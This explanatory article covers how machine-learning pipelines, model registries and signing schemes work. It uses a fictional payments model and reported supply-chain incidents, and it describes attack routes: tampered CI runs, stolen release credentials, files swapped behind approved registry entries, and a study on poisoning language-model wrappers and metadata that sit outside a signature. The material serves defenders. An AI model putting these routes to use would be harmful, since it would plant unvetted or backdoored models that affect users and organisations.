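# Detecting software supply-chain compromise in machine-learning pipelines: unsigned runs and unauthorised model promotion

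## How a trained model reaches production

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from its weights, which are numbers that a training process has adjusted to fit example data. Companies use such models to score payments, rank search results, read medical scans and answer questions. Many retrain them every week or every night, so they automate the route from the training machine to the servers that handle customer requests rather than move each new version by hand. A pipeline, a fixed sequence of automated steps, prepares the data, trains the model and tests it. A catalogue called the model registry keeps track of the versions. A person or a program then marks one version as the one to use.

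A model's software supply chain is everything that goes into it: the code, the data, third-party packages, and the machines and accounts used to produce it. A supply-chain compromise is an unauthorised change to any of these that ends up in the finished product. It can expose users to an unvetted model, meaning one whose exact bytes have not passed the required tests and approvals. Two gaps make this easier, and both also arise by accident. An unsigned run is a pipeline execution that leaves no verifiable signed record of what it did and produced. An unauthorised promotion puts a model into use against the organisation's rules on who may promote models, which models they may promote, and what evidence they need. Detecting either requires knowing what traces an ordinary release leaves.

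In this section's example, a fictional payments company uses a model called fraud-scorer to give every card payment a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of fraud. The company blocks payments that score too high. Version 40 is in production, and version 41 is about to replace it.

### From a commit to a tested model

Version 41 begins as a code change. A data scientist adds a new input to the model, the number of countries where a card appeared in the past day, and saves the change as a commit in the company's shared code repository. A colleague reviews the commit and agrees to merge it into the main code. Both use their own logins, and the repository records the commit's identifier (4be19c), the author, the reviewer and the times.

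The merge triggers the company's CI/CD system. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every change as soon as it joins the shared code, and continuous delivery (CD) gets passing changes ready for release. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning operations, describes the field as combining these two practices with the trial and error of model development. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), by the security company JFrog, points out that an ordinary pipeline might rebuild a program overnight because the code changed, whereas a machine-learning pipeline might retrain a model because the data changed. This matters to anyone reading the records later, because a new fraud-scorer can appear without a new commit, and two models from the same commit can differ.

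For version 41, the CI service starts run 2208. A pipeline run is one execution of the automated steps that build, train, test or publish a model, with its own identifier, log and final status. A run has no login of its own, but it has to read the payments database and write to company storage. Many teams paste a permanent password or key into the pipeline's settings, where anyone who copies it can use it until somebody changes it. A better option is an identity token, a short-lived credential that identifies the person or workflow making a request. The token for run 2208 identifies the source of the request as the release workflow of the fraud-scorer repository at commit 4be19c. The cloud provider checks the token and grants the run a role, a set of permissions that expires within the hour. MLflow's *Automating AI Model Registry Updates for Engineers* also recommends roles tied to the individual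 job over long-lived credentials.

The first job in the run prepares data. It runs under a role that can read payment records and write to one storage folder. The job pulls a year of transactions that investigators have marked as fraudulent or legitimate, removes duplicates, fills in missing values, and holds out a tenth of the records from training. The database's access log shows the role and the time. The job writes out the prepared data and a digest of each file.

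Those files are artefacts, meaning files or sets of files that a run produces or uses, such as model weights, a package or a container image (a bundle of a program with the libraries it needs). A digest is a short fingerprint computed from an artefact's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing any byte gives a different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so two people can check whether they hold the same file by comparing digests. Comparing file names is not enough, because anyone with write access can put new contents under an old name.

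Next, a training job on a machine with graphics processors loads the prepared data, fits the model and uploads the weights, whose digest begins 7d1e, to storage. The job logs its settings, the commit, and the digests of the data and the container image to an experiment tracker, a database of training attempts. MLflow, an open-source platform that many companies use for both tracking and registration, also calls each such entry a "run", but an MLflow run identifier points to a training record, while a pipeline run identifier points to an execution in the CI service. Neither identifier leads to the other unless somebody records both, so MLflow advises storing the CI identifier beside the model version.

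An evaluation job then fetches the weights under a third role, which can read but not overwrite them. It recomputes the digest, runs the model on payments not used in training, and compares the results with version 40's. Version 41 catches slightly more fraud at the same rate of false alarms, so it passes. The test report includes the digest 7d1e to identify the exact weights tested, because the name fraud-scorer alone would not.

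The run signs its output before it finishes. A digital signature relies on a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over some data, usually a digest. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that data and that it hasn't changed since. A valid signature doesn't show whether the model is any good. Identity tokens use the same mechanism. The CI service signs each token, and the cloud provider verifies the signature before it grants temporary access to a role.

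In MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, a "model signature" describes the model's inputs and outputs and is not a cryptographic signature. Databricks, a company that hosts MLflow, requires a model signature for models in its Unity Catalog registry, but a model from an unsigned run can still meet that requirement.

### What the registry holds

The last job in run 2208 registers the model as a new version of fraud-scorer, and the registry assigns it the next number, 41. The job runs under a role that is allowed to create versions but not approve them. The registry logs the role, the time and the new version.

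A model registry is a catalogue that lists model versions and records which one is approved or in production. Each entry usually points to model files stored elsewhere. JFrog calls the registry an organisation's single source of truth for models, which is fair for names and version numbers but suggests that the registry contains the models themselves. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* splits the system into a database for metadata and an "artifact store" for large files such as weights, typically cheap object storage like Amazon S3. MLflow's *Backend Stores* lists the metadata in the database, including identifiers, start and end times, parameters, metrics and tags.

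A model registry's metadata and the model files it describes can be stored in accounts with different owners. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a managed version of MLflow, and AWS's *Accelerate generative AI development using managed MLflow on Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a setup that keeps the metadata in an account that AWS runs and the model files in a storage bucket in the customer's own account. Permission to edit the registry is then granted separately from permission to write to the bucket, and different people may well hold the two permissions.

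SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, has a similar registry. AWS's *create_model_package* lists the fields in the request that creates an entry. The request can include the storage address of the model files, the container image and its digest, the code repository and commit, the addresses of evaluation reports, and an approval status. When the caller describes the model files in the structured form, the address is required and the ETag is optional. An ETag is a label that S3, AWS's storage service, attaches to an object's contents, and it changes when the contents change. It is weaker evidence than a digest the pipeline computed itself, because S3 does not always derive it from the whole file in one pass.

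A model's version number counts registrations and does not identify the file's contents. If the file at the recorded address changes, the entry for version 41 will still show the same number, metrics and author, and only a stored digest would reveal the change. MLflow therefore recommends recording the digest, the commit, a reference to the data snapshot and the evaluation results before anyone changes a version's state. In MLflow these typically go into tags, free-form labels that make the digest easy to find. A user with the right permission can also edit or delete tags, so they are a poor place to keep the only copy.

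A model can be in the registry even if no pipeline run produced it. MLflow's registry links each version to the run, logged model or notebook recorded as its origin, but MLflow also gives instructions for registering a model that was trained elsewhere and saved to disk. Teams have good reasons to do this, such as bringing in older models when they adopt MLflow. For these models, the link leads back only to when the model was logged, and the training may have happened on any machine.

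### Approval, promotion and deployment

Patel and colleagues describe the usual next step as a gated approval that combines automated performance checks with manual review. At the payments company, a model-risk reviewer logs in under a personal account, reads the test report, confirms that its digest matches the one in the registry, and approves version 41. The registry logs the reviewer's identity, the version and the time. This registry change, called promotion, makes a model version eligible for use in production.

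A deployment job then runs under another role, which can read approved models and update the live service. It fetches the weights, checks the digest again and loads them into an inference server, a program that answers scoring requests over the network. (Some companies build the model into the application instead.) The deployment log records version 41, digest 7d1e and the time of the switch, after which version 41 scores payments.

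The promotion step differs between model registries, and MLflow has changed how its own works. In its older design, every version had one of four stages: None, Staging, Production or Archived. Software that requested the Production model received the most recent version in that stage. MLflow deprecated stages in release 2.9.0 after users found them too rigid, and it acknowledges that administrators could not set access controls on them. MLflow has now reached release 3.18.0, but its registry overview still describes moving models between Staging and Production, and the sample code in its article on automation does the same.

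The replacement is the alias, a named reference that someone can point at any version and later move to another. At a company using MLflow, the alias "champion" would point at version 40 of fraud-scorer until the promotion moves it to version 41. The production code loads whichever version is champion, so it picks up the new model at the next load without a code change. Moving an alias can therefore promote and deploy a model in one call. An approval label, such as a tag that reads "validation_status: approved", is separate from the alias. A user with permission to move the alias can point it at a version whose tag still reads "pending", unless the company's own pipeline checks the tag first.

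MLflow controls access mainly through separate registered models for each environment. A company can keep one for development and another for production, restrict who may write to the second, and promote a model by copying a version across. Databricks, which allows up to ten custom aliases in place of the four stages, gives the example of data scientists having read-only access to production models. MLflow's preferred arrangement for mature teams is to move the training code from one environment to the next and train a separate model in each. This keeps hand-copied files out of production. However, training seldom reproduces a model exactly, so the production weights usually differ from those tested in staging, and the model has to be evaluated again after the final training.

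SageMaker records the approval decision on each model version as a status of PendingManualApproval, Approved or Rejected. In the project templates that AWS supplies, changing the status to Approved starts a deployment, even if the version was previously rejected, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. Changing it from Approved to Rejected starts a deployment of the latest version that is still approved, so rejecting version 41 would normally bring back version 40. Outside those templates, a status change leads to deployment only if a rule is set up to respond to the approval event. A pipeline step can set the status to Approved when a metric clears a threshold, so a reader has to check the log to learn whether a person or a script approved the version.

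In November 2024, AWS added customer-defined lifecycle stages, such as Development, QA and Production, each with its own status. Unlike MLflow's old stages, these come with permissions. In AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples*, a quality-assurance specialist may approve or reject a model at the QA stage but may only request approval for Production. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* also describes event notifications and a history of each model's transitions.

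An alias points at one version at a time, so "champion" identifies the model that production should be using, but it does not record which versions it pointed at before. Several SageMaker versions can be Approved at once, so the status shows which versions may run but not which are running. In both cases, the missing information has to come from logs.

### What makes a promotion sound

A sound promotion meets three conditions, whichever product is used. The evidence for them is held in different systems, so a registry entry alone cannot confirm that all three were met, even if it looks in order.

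1. **The promoted bytes are the tested bytes.** The digest in the evaluation report, the digest that the reviewer approved and the digest that the production server loaded are identical. For version 41 all three begin 7d1e, and the full strings match. Agreement on a name, a version number or a storage address is not enough.
2. **The bytes came from an approved run.** The CI service shows that run 2208 executed the company's release workflow on a reviewed commit, finished successfully and produced an artefact with that digest. A model from a laptop might score just as well on the test data and would still fail this condition.
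3. **Someone entitled to approve the model did so.** The registry's log ties the approval to an identity that held the reviewer's role at the time, and the approval covers this version and came after its tests. Where the rules allow a program to approve, the same condition applies to the program's identity. At the payments company they do not, and they also bar the author of a change from approving the model that results, so the data scientist who wrote commit 4be19c could not have promoted version 41.

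## How an unvetted model gets promoted

An unsigned or tampered run is a problem with the pipeline, an unvetted model with a file, and an unauthorised promotion with a decision in the registry. Any of these four problems can occur without the others. An investigator who treats them as one problem will raise alarms about harmless runs and may accept a dangerous model because it has a valid signature.

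### Four problems that can occur separately

An unsigned run can be harmless. Suppose the payments company retests version 41 of fraud-scorer every night on the day's new payments, and one night the signing service is down. Run 2215 finishes the tests and saves its report without a signature. Nobody altered anything, version 41 had already been tested and approved, and the registry did not change. The company lacks a signed report for that night, but it can produce one by running the tests again.

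A tampered run is one whose code, inputs, tools or environment someone altered without authority. It can still produce a valid signature. Suppose that on the following night an attacker replaces the tool that writes the test report with a version that also sends the attacker the database password. Run 2216 tests version 41, the same model as before, then writes a correct report and signs it. The signature is valid because the run had proper access to the signing key.

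Tampering of this kind happens on a large scale. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes a campaign on GitHub, a site where developers store code and run pipelines. On 8 October 2026, two accounts added a workflow to hundreds of repositories that they had permission to change. The workflow was labelled as a security audit, but it collected passwords and keys and sent them to an outside server. The security company Socket found the workflow file in tens of thousands of repositories, including two AI projects, and confirmed that it had run in some of them. A day after the attack, Socket had seen no malicious packages on the two public package catalogues it checked.

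Every model is unvetted at first. An ordinary signed run produces version 42 of fraud-scorer, which stays in the registry until the evaluation job and the review are complete. It does no harm as long as it scores no real payments. Changing one byte of version 41 would also make that version unvetted, even though the registry would still list it as approved.

A vetted model can also be harmful. An attacker who adds false labels to the training data might produce a version that misses one kind of fraud, and that version would pass the tests if the test payments included no fraud of that kind. Vetting establishes only that a specific model file passed specific tests and was approved.

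An unauthorised promotion can involve a good model. Suppose version 41 starts blocking honest customers at two in the morning, and an on-call engineer borrows an administrator's password to put version 40 back into production. Version 40 came from a sound, signed run and passed every check last month, but the engineer had no right to promote it. Going back to version 40 may have been the sensible decision, which is a good reason to write rules for emergencies in advance.

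Customers are at risk when an unvetted model gets promoted. Someone can cause this by altering a run, registering a model that no run produced, replacing the stored files behind an approved registry entry, or using permissions they stole or should never have had to promote a model. Real attacks often combine these methods.

### Altering a run

A change to a run's code, its data, the packages it installs or the tools it calls can change the model it produces. Altered code is the easiest to spot. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attacks on machine-learning systems that IBM X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to break into their systems, has carried out for clients. In one, the intruder finds an access token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to change a file in a training project. The training environment fetches and runs the new code, which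 gives the intruder control of a SageMaker machine. Hawkins notes that such machines often hold credentials for other systems, including the experiment tracker and the company's data stores.

If this happened to fraud-scorer, the run would fail the requirement that a model's bytes come from an approved run, because no colleague had reviewed the commit. The repository's history would show that the review was missing, unless the intruder could also switch off the review rule.

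Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* describes data poisoning, in which an attacker with access to the training data adds or changes records to influence the finished model. This doesn't change the commit, so for fraud-scorer an investigator would have to look at the database's access log, or compare the digests of the prepared data with those from a known good copy.

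Altered tools are harder to notice because the company's own files do not change. The best-known recent example began with Trivy, a free scanner that many teams run in their pipelines to find known security flaws. According to Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the scanner's GitHub pipeline in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) adds that the team did not replace them all at once, so the attacker could capture new tokens before the old ones stopped working.

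On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to change 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that runs the scanner in GitHub pipelines. They also changed all seven tags of a related component and published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. A tag is a readable name for a commit, and anyone with sufficient rights can move it to a different commit. A pipeline that loaded trivy-action by a changed tag therefore ran the attackers' code, which stole passwords, cloud tokens and keys from the machine. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about three hours for version 0.69.4 and about twelve for trivy-action.

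The stolen credentials led to more victims. GitLab dates the same group's attack on KICS, another security scanner, to 23 March, and its attack on LiteLLM to 24 March. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a company's software send requests to AI models from many providers. Its pipeline used Trivy for security checks. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy every time it ran. It did not fix a version number or check the file's digest, so it picked up the malicious release automatically.

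A run like this can look sound because the CI service would show the right workflow, a reviewed commit and a successful finish. The payments company looks for these three things when it checks that a model came from an approved run. The run still breaks that requirement in substance, because nobody approved the tool it used. An investigator could see this from the run's records only if those records included the version and digest of every tool.

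### Registering a model that no run produced

Once the attackers had credentials from LiteLLM's pipeline, they could publish packages without using it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence suggested that someone had bypassed the official workflows and uploaded malicious packages directly to PyPI, the public catalogue Python programmers install packages from. The two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared there on 24 March.

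The security company CloudSEK gives a different account. It says, in an August blog post quoted by Cyber Daily, that LiteLLM's own build produced and published the two versions. LiteLLM's account is more convincing because GitLab also describes an attacker publishing with stolen credentials, but LiteLLM wrote its account before the investigation had finished. The difference matters to an investigator because a direct upload leaves a release with no matching run, whereas a tampered build leaves a run that matches the release and may look normal.

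Model registries that accept models trained elsewhere, as MLflow's does, are open to the same kind of bypass. Anyone with permission to create versions could upload weights from a laptop as version 42 of fraud-scorer. If the registry accepts whatever the caller enters, they could also copy the commit identifier and test report link from version 41. The model would still break the requirement that the bytes came from an approved run, because no run in the CI service would have produced an artefact with version 42's digest. An older model that a team imports for legitimate reasons would also have no matching run, so a missing run is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

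The March attack on LiteLLM was large, but sources disagree about how long it lasted. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI (2026) later measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably better. It also estimated that programmers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, and that 40–50% of those installations take the newest version instead of specifying one.

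The malicious code looked for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, and in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. A training job could be at risk even if it didn't use LiteLLM directly, because another package could install it as a dependency. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins the versions of the packages it installs.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the archive held 433,909 files, and that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 records from pipeline machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, which made its own list of exposed companies, cautions that some of them may not have been compromised. These figures do not show that anyone altered a model at these companies, though some of the stolen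 credentials could have made that possible.

### Replacing the files behind an approved entry

Because a registry entry and its model files often have separate permissions, an attacker may be able to change the files without touching the entry. In its 2025 work, IBM X-Force Red tested this on SageMaker using credentials that could read and write files in S3 but had read-only access to SageMaker. Hawkins gives these permissions as the minimum for the attack.

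The read access was enough to find a registered model and the storage address of its files. The tester downloaded the files, altered one and uploaded the result to the same address. None of this required permission to edit the registry. Once someone deployed the model, the altered file would run the tester's code and give the tester control of the server.

Hawkins names AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for S3, which covers every storage bucket in an account, as the source of the storage rights. A backup program or a data engineer might well have this policy, and a company that checks only registry permissions would leave them out of its list of who can change its production models.

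The test used a model saved as a pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but someone with write access could still replace the model's weights with ones that, for example, give one merchant's payments a low fraud score.

A second test, on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning service, began with a phishing attack that obtained a data scientist's access token. The data scientist's ordinary permissions allowed the tester to download a registered model. The tester then altered it and uploaded the new files to the model's underlying storage. The result was the same as on SageMaker. An investigator reading the logs would see a real data scientist's account handling models, which is part of the job.

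Suppose an attacker replaced the stored weights for version 41 of fraud-scorer the day after its approval. The registry entry would look the same, but the file's digest would begin c92b instead of 7d1e, which breaks the requirement that the promoted bytes are the tested bytes. The payments company's deployment job checks the digest and would reject the file. But if a server restarts a week later, it may fetch the weights again without that check, so a swap can reach customers even after a sound promotion. The storage log would show a write that no pipeline run accounts for, and Hawkins has published log queries that look for signs of this.

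X-Force Red has used these methods against its clients' systems, but Hawkins does not say how many companies the team tested or how often it failed. The tests are good evidence that the attack works when someone has the listed permissions, but they provide little evidence of how many companies are exposed.

There is much less evidence of real attackers swapping a model. The Trivy and LiteLLM attacks targeted packages and pipeline tools, and the published accounts do not describe any change to a model's weights. The closest real case in IBM's work is one that Hawkins and Thompson mention, in which someone modified more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to give an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. That case did not involve replacing an approved version inside a company's own registry. Public reports may understate how often such swaps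 happen, because a company that never recomputes the digests of its stored models is unlikely to notice one.

### Promoting with stolen or excessive rights

The simplest way to promote an unvetted model is to use a stolen password or token to log in as someone who is allowed to promote models. This breaks the requirement that an authorised person approve the model, but the log will still show that person's name, even though they knew nothing about the promotion.

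Someone with excessive rights can promote an unvetted model without stealing credentials. If the payments company had saved time by letting the role that registers models also approve them, anyone able to change the pipeline's code could have made the pipeline approve its own model. A data scientist who can move MLflow's "champion" alias has similar power.

LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, shows how much an attacker can do with stolen rights, even against a company that has recently improved its defences. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, after March the company had moved its releases to a private repository, begun signing its container images, and restricted publishing to one account, used from a single laptop in its office.

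The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the sequence from LiteLLM's own investigation:

- **27 May:** Someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public repository by mistake. It contained the master key to a company system for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but did not cancel this one.
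- **10 October:** An attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's account. The token gave full access to every repository. The attacker then ran workflows from temporary branches to steal two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those runs minutes later.
- **21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 UTC:** The attacker overrode the protections on the code and changed the release pipeline to build from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.
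- **21 October, 11:39 UTC:** The malicious version, 1.107.0, began to appear on PyPI. Container images followed at 11:46.
- **21 October, 11:53 UTC:** The attacker began deleting the records of the release runs.

LiteLLM normally required the account in its office to approve each release. Earlier in the week of the attack, it had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and could therefore satisfy the two-person rule alone, using one token to start the release and the other to approve it.

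LiteLLM (2026) later wrote that its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The run had been tampered with, but its output was signed and the approval came from an authorised account. A check for only a signature and two names would have let the release through.

Other evidence did not fit. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for the container image gave the lookalike repository as the source. IT-Administrator notes that the official source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so the published package did not match the code it was supposed to come from. Deleting the run records made the investigation harder, but it also left a published release with no run to explain it. (Help Net Security's report, from the day after the attack, repeats LiteLLM's early theory that the tokens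 had leaked through log files. LiteLLM's finished investigation replaced that theory with the uncancelled key.)

An outside researcher reported the attack 27 minutes after the first upload. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23 UTC, and by 14:20 all the affected image tags on Docker Hub, a public catalogue of container images, had been removed or cleaned. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations is probably much smaller. As in March, the product was a package, not a model, but a model pipeline with the same approval rule would have the same weakness.

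An unauthorised release can be a change to only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message, without new weights or a new package. In May 2025, xAI said in a statement on X that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, on 14 May without authorisation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and users saw Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

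xAI's statement did not mention any change to the model's weights. If only the prompt changed, a comparison of the weights' digests before and after 14 May would have found nothing wrong, while the system that users talked to behaved differently. The weakness was in the rule about who may release a change, and in how much that rule covered in practice.

The payments company has a similar gap if it protects only fraud-scorer's weights. An employee could raise the cut-off for blocking payments from 0.90 to 0.99, which would let more fraud through without changing the version 41 that the reviewer approved. To catch that, the company would have to treat the cut-off as part of the release, with its own digest, tests and named approver.

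## What a signature on a model proves

A company can protect a model's weights and its cut-off together by signing both files as one release. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a public format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers at Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and elsewhere developed it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as working for model files of any type and size. A valid OMS signature shows that nobody has changed the files since a particular signer signed them, but not that the signer built the model properly, tested it or had permission to release it.

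### Signing and checking a release

Suppose the release of fraud-scorer version 41 consists of three files: the weights, a list of the inputs the model expects, and a settings file containing the 0.90 cut-off. Run 2208 signs the release in four steps:

1. It computes a digest of each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the available methods.
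2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, a fixed layout in which the same list always produces the same bytes.
4. It signs the manifest with a private key, then saves the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model.

The manifest records which files belong together. If the company signed each file separately, an intruder could combine version 41's weights with version 40's settings, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest partly to prevent such mismatches. Keeping the signature in its own file leaves the model unaltered, so the same method works for every model format.

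The deployment job checks the release before loading it. It confirms that the signature comes from the expected signer and matches the manifest. It then computes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares each one with the manifest. Suppose someone with write access to the storage bucket raised the cut-off to 0.99 after run 2208 signed the release:

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest at deployment | Match |
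|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7d1e… | 7d1e… | Yes |
| Input list | 30ab… | 30ab… | Yes |
| Settings | 94f2… | e58c… | No |

The signature is still valid for the manifest, but the settings file does not match its digest in the manifest, so the job rejects the whole release. If the intruder replaced 94f2 with e58c in the manifest, the signature would no longer match the manifest. If they also signed the new manifest with their own key, every digest would match and the signature would be valid, but the signer would be wrong. The deployment job therefore has to get the expected signer from the company's own policy, because an intruder could have changed anything stored with the model.

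If the manifest does not list a file, it has no digest to check that file against. CoSAI suggests that model hubs, the sites that store and distribute models, could reject releases that contain unlisted files.

CoSAI also recommends signing a model as soon as possible after creating it, and checking the signature both after download and just before loading. At the payments company, a server that restarts a week after a legitimate promotion might fetch weights that have since been swapped. Checking the signature at every load would catch the swap.

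### Stored keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the choice determines what an attacker must steal to forge a signature.

The simplest choice is a stored key. The payments company creates a key pair, keeps the private key where the release pipeline can reach it, and gives the public key to the deployment job. Anyone who copies the private key can sign a model on any machine, and it will look like a real release. This is a serious weakness because the malicious version of Trivy searched pipeline machines for keys. A hardware device that signs without releasing its key makes copying much harder. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the package page for the OMS software, lists support for such devices. An intruder who controls the pipeline could still have the device sign a malicious model.

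With a certificate chain, the deployment job trusts a certificate authority instead of one key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or system. The company's security team could run the authority and issue a certificate to the release pipeline. The deployment job would follow the signatures from that certificate back to the authority's root certificate, which it already holds. The company could then replace the pipeline's key without updating every server. A thief who copied the key could still use it until its certificate expired or the servers received notice that the company had cancelled the certificate.

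Keyless signing removes the long-lived private key. It comes from Sigstore, an open-source project under OpenSSF, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for machine-learning pipelines. The name is slightly misleading, because every signing still involves a key pair. For run 2208, it would work like this:

1. The run creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with its identity token.
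2. The authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the fraud-scorer release workflow.
3. The run signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. The run sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log, an append-only record of signing events in which people can detect later changes.
5. The run stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry beside the model.

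The company's policy names the expected workflow and the identity provider that confirms the workflow's identity (here, the CI service), so the deployment job doesn't need a separate public key for fraud-scorer. The policy must name both because another provider could issue a token with the same workflow name.

An attacker needs a valid token for the release workflow to forge a keyless signature, and usually gets one by taking over the workflow. In LiteLLM's second compromise, the attacker changed the release pipeline, so keyless signing would not have stopped them. Keyless signing also adds organisations that the company has to trust. A hacked identity provider or certificate authority could help an attacker sign in the workflow's name, although the transparency log makes such misuse easier to discover.

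### What the transparency log shows

A transparency log is useful only if its operator cannot quietly remove an entry. To prevent this, the log builds a tree of digests. It computes a digest of every entry, joins the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one digest, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root, which would change if any entry were changed.

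An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree without requiring a copy of the whole log. Suppose the log has eight entries and run 2208's entry is the third. The proof consists of three digests: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The deployment job combines the digest of entry 3 with that of entry 4, combines the result with the digest for entries 1 and 2, and then combines that with the digest for entries 5 to 8. If the final result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. A log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* digests per proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30, which take up just under a kilobyte with SHA-256.

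The proof is stored with the model, and according to Sigstore, users can still verify the model after the short-lived certificate has expired. To do so, they also need a trustworthy timestamp, from the log or a separate timestamping service, to show that the run signed the model while the certificate was valid.

Anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for a similar proof that the current tree still contains all the earlier entries. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to different people, so users or independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

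A public log shows everyone which identity signed something and when, but it does not contain the model itself. The payments company could search the log for signatures made under its workflow's identity that don't match any of its runs. Competitors could also use the log to learn the names of the company's repositories and how often it releases models. A company that wants to avoid this can run a private Sigstore service, which OMS supports.

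A thief with a stored key can sign a model without recording the signature in the log, and an unsigned model leaves no entry. A malicious release from a hijacked workflow does appear in the log, but its entry may look like any other.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the signature check succeeds, the payments company knows that its files are identical to those someone signed with a particular key or identity. The signature identifies the signer only as reliably as the owner controls that key or identity.

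A signature on the files does not show how the model was trained. Version 42 of fraud-scorer could have a valid signature from the release workflow even if someone had put false labels in its training data. A run can also sign a model before anyone tests it, and a signed pickle file can still contain malicious code. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

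A producer can sign further claims about a model, such as its test score or its provenance. In CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to trust, and they trust a producer less if one of its claims turns out to be false. A signed test score shows who reported it and that nobody has altered the report. The score may still be wrong, and users may not find out until the model has caused harm.

The timing of the signature also matters. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and a signature added at publication would then cover the altered files. In an experiment, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed models on upload under the uploader's account. Such a signature shows which account uploaded the model and lets users detect later changes to the files. If an intruder had already changed the files on the uploader's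 laptop, however, the site would sign those changes too. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that a "signed" status confirms a model's authenticity.

An outdated model can also carry a valid signature. An intruder with access to storage could replace all of version 41's files, including the signature, with those from version 38. The company's release workflow signed version 38, so the check would succeed and the outdated model would start scoring payments. To catch this, the deployment job has to compare the release with the one the reviewer approved. CoSAI describes a single root digest for the whole manifest, which would make this comparison easy.

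### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests what can happen when a signature covers a model's weights but not the smaller files that accompany them. It studies language models and models that also interpret images. Such models usually run inside a wrapper, a program that builds the prompt, formats the answer and reads some of its settings from a metadata file.

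The researchers left the weights alone and changed the wrapper and the metadata so that the two files together would alter the model's answers. The wrapper altered answers only when the metadata contained matching values, so inspecting either file alone was unlikely to reveal the problem. For safety, the alterations to the answers were harmless, such as a visible banner or an extra disclaimer.

Across fifteen models, the altered output appeared in 90–100% of cases without any defence, and in 73–82% when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or metadata. A signature on unchanged weights has no obvious way to interfere with the wrapper, so this drop is not good evidence that partial signing helps. The mechanism that triggered the change worked every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to differences in how the tasks display, read and filter text.

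Accuracy tests could miss this kind of change, because scoring software often ignores any text added to the answer. On a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%.

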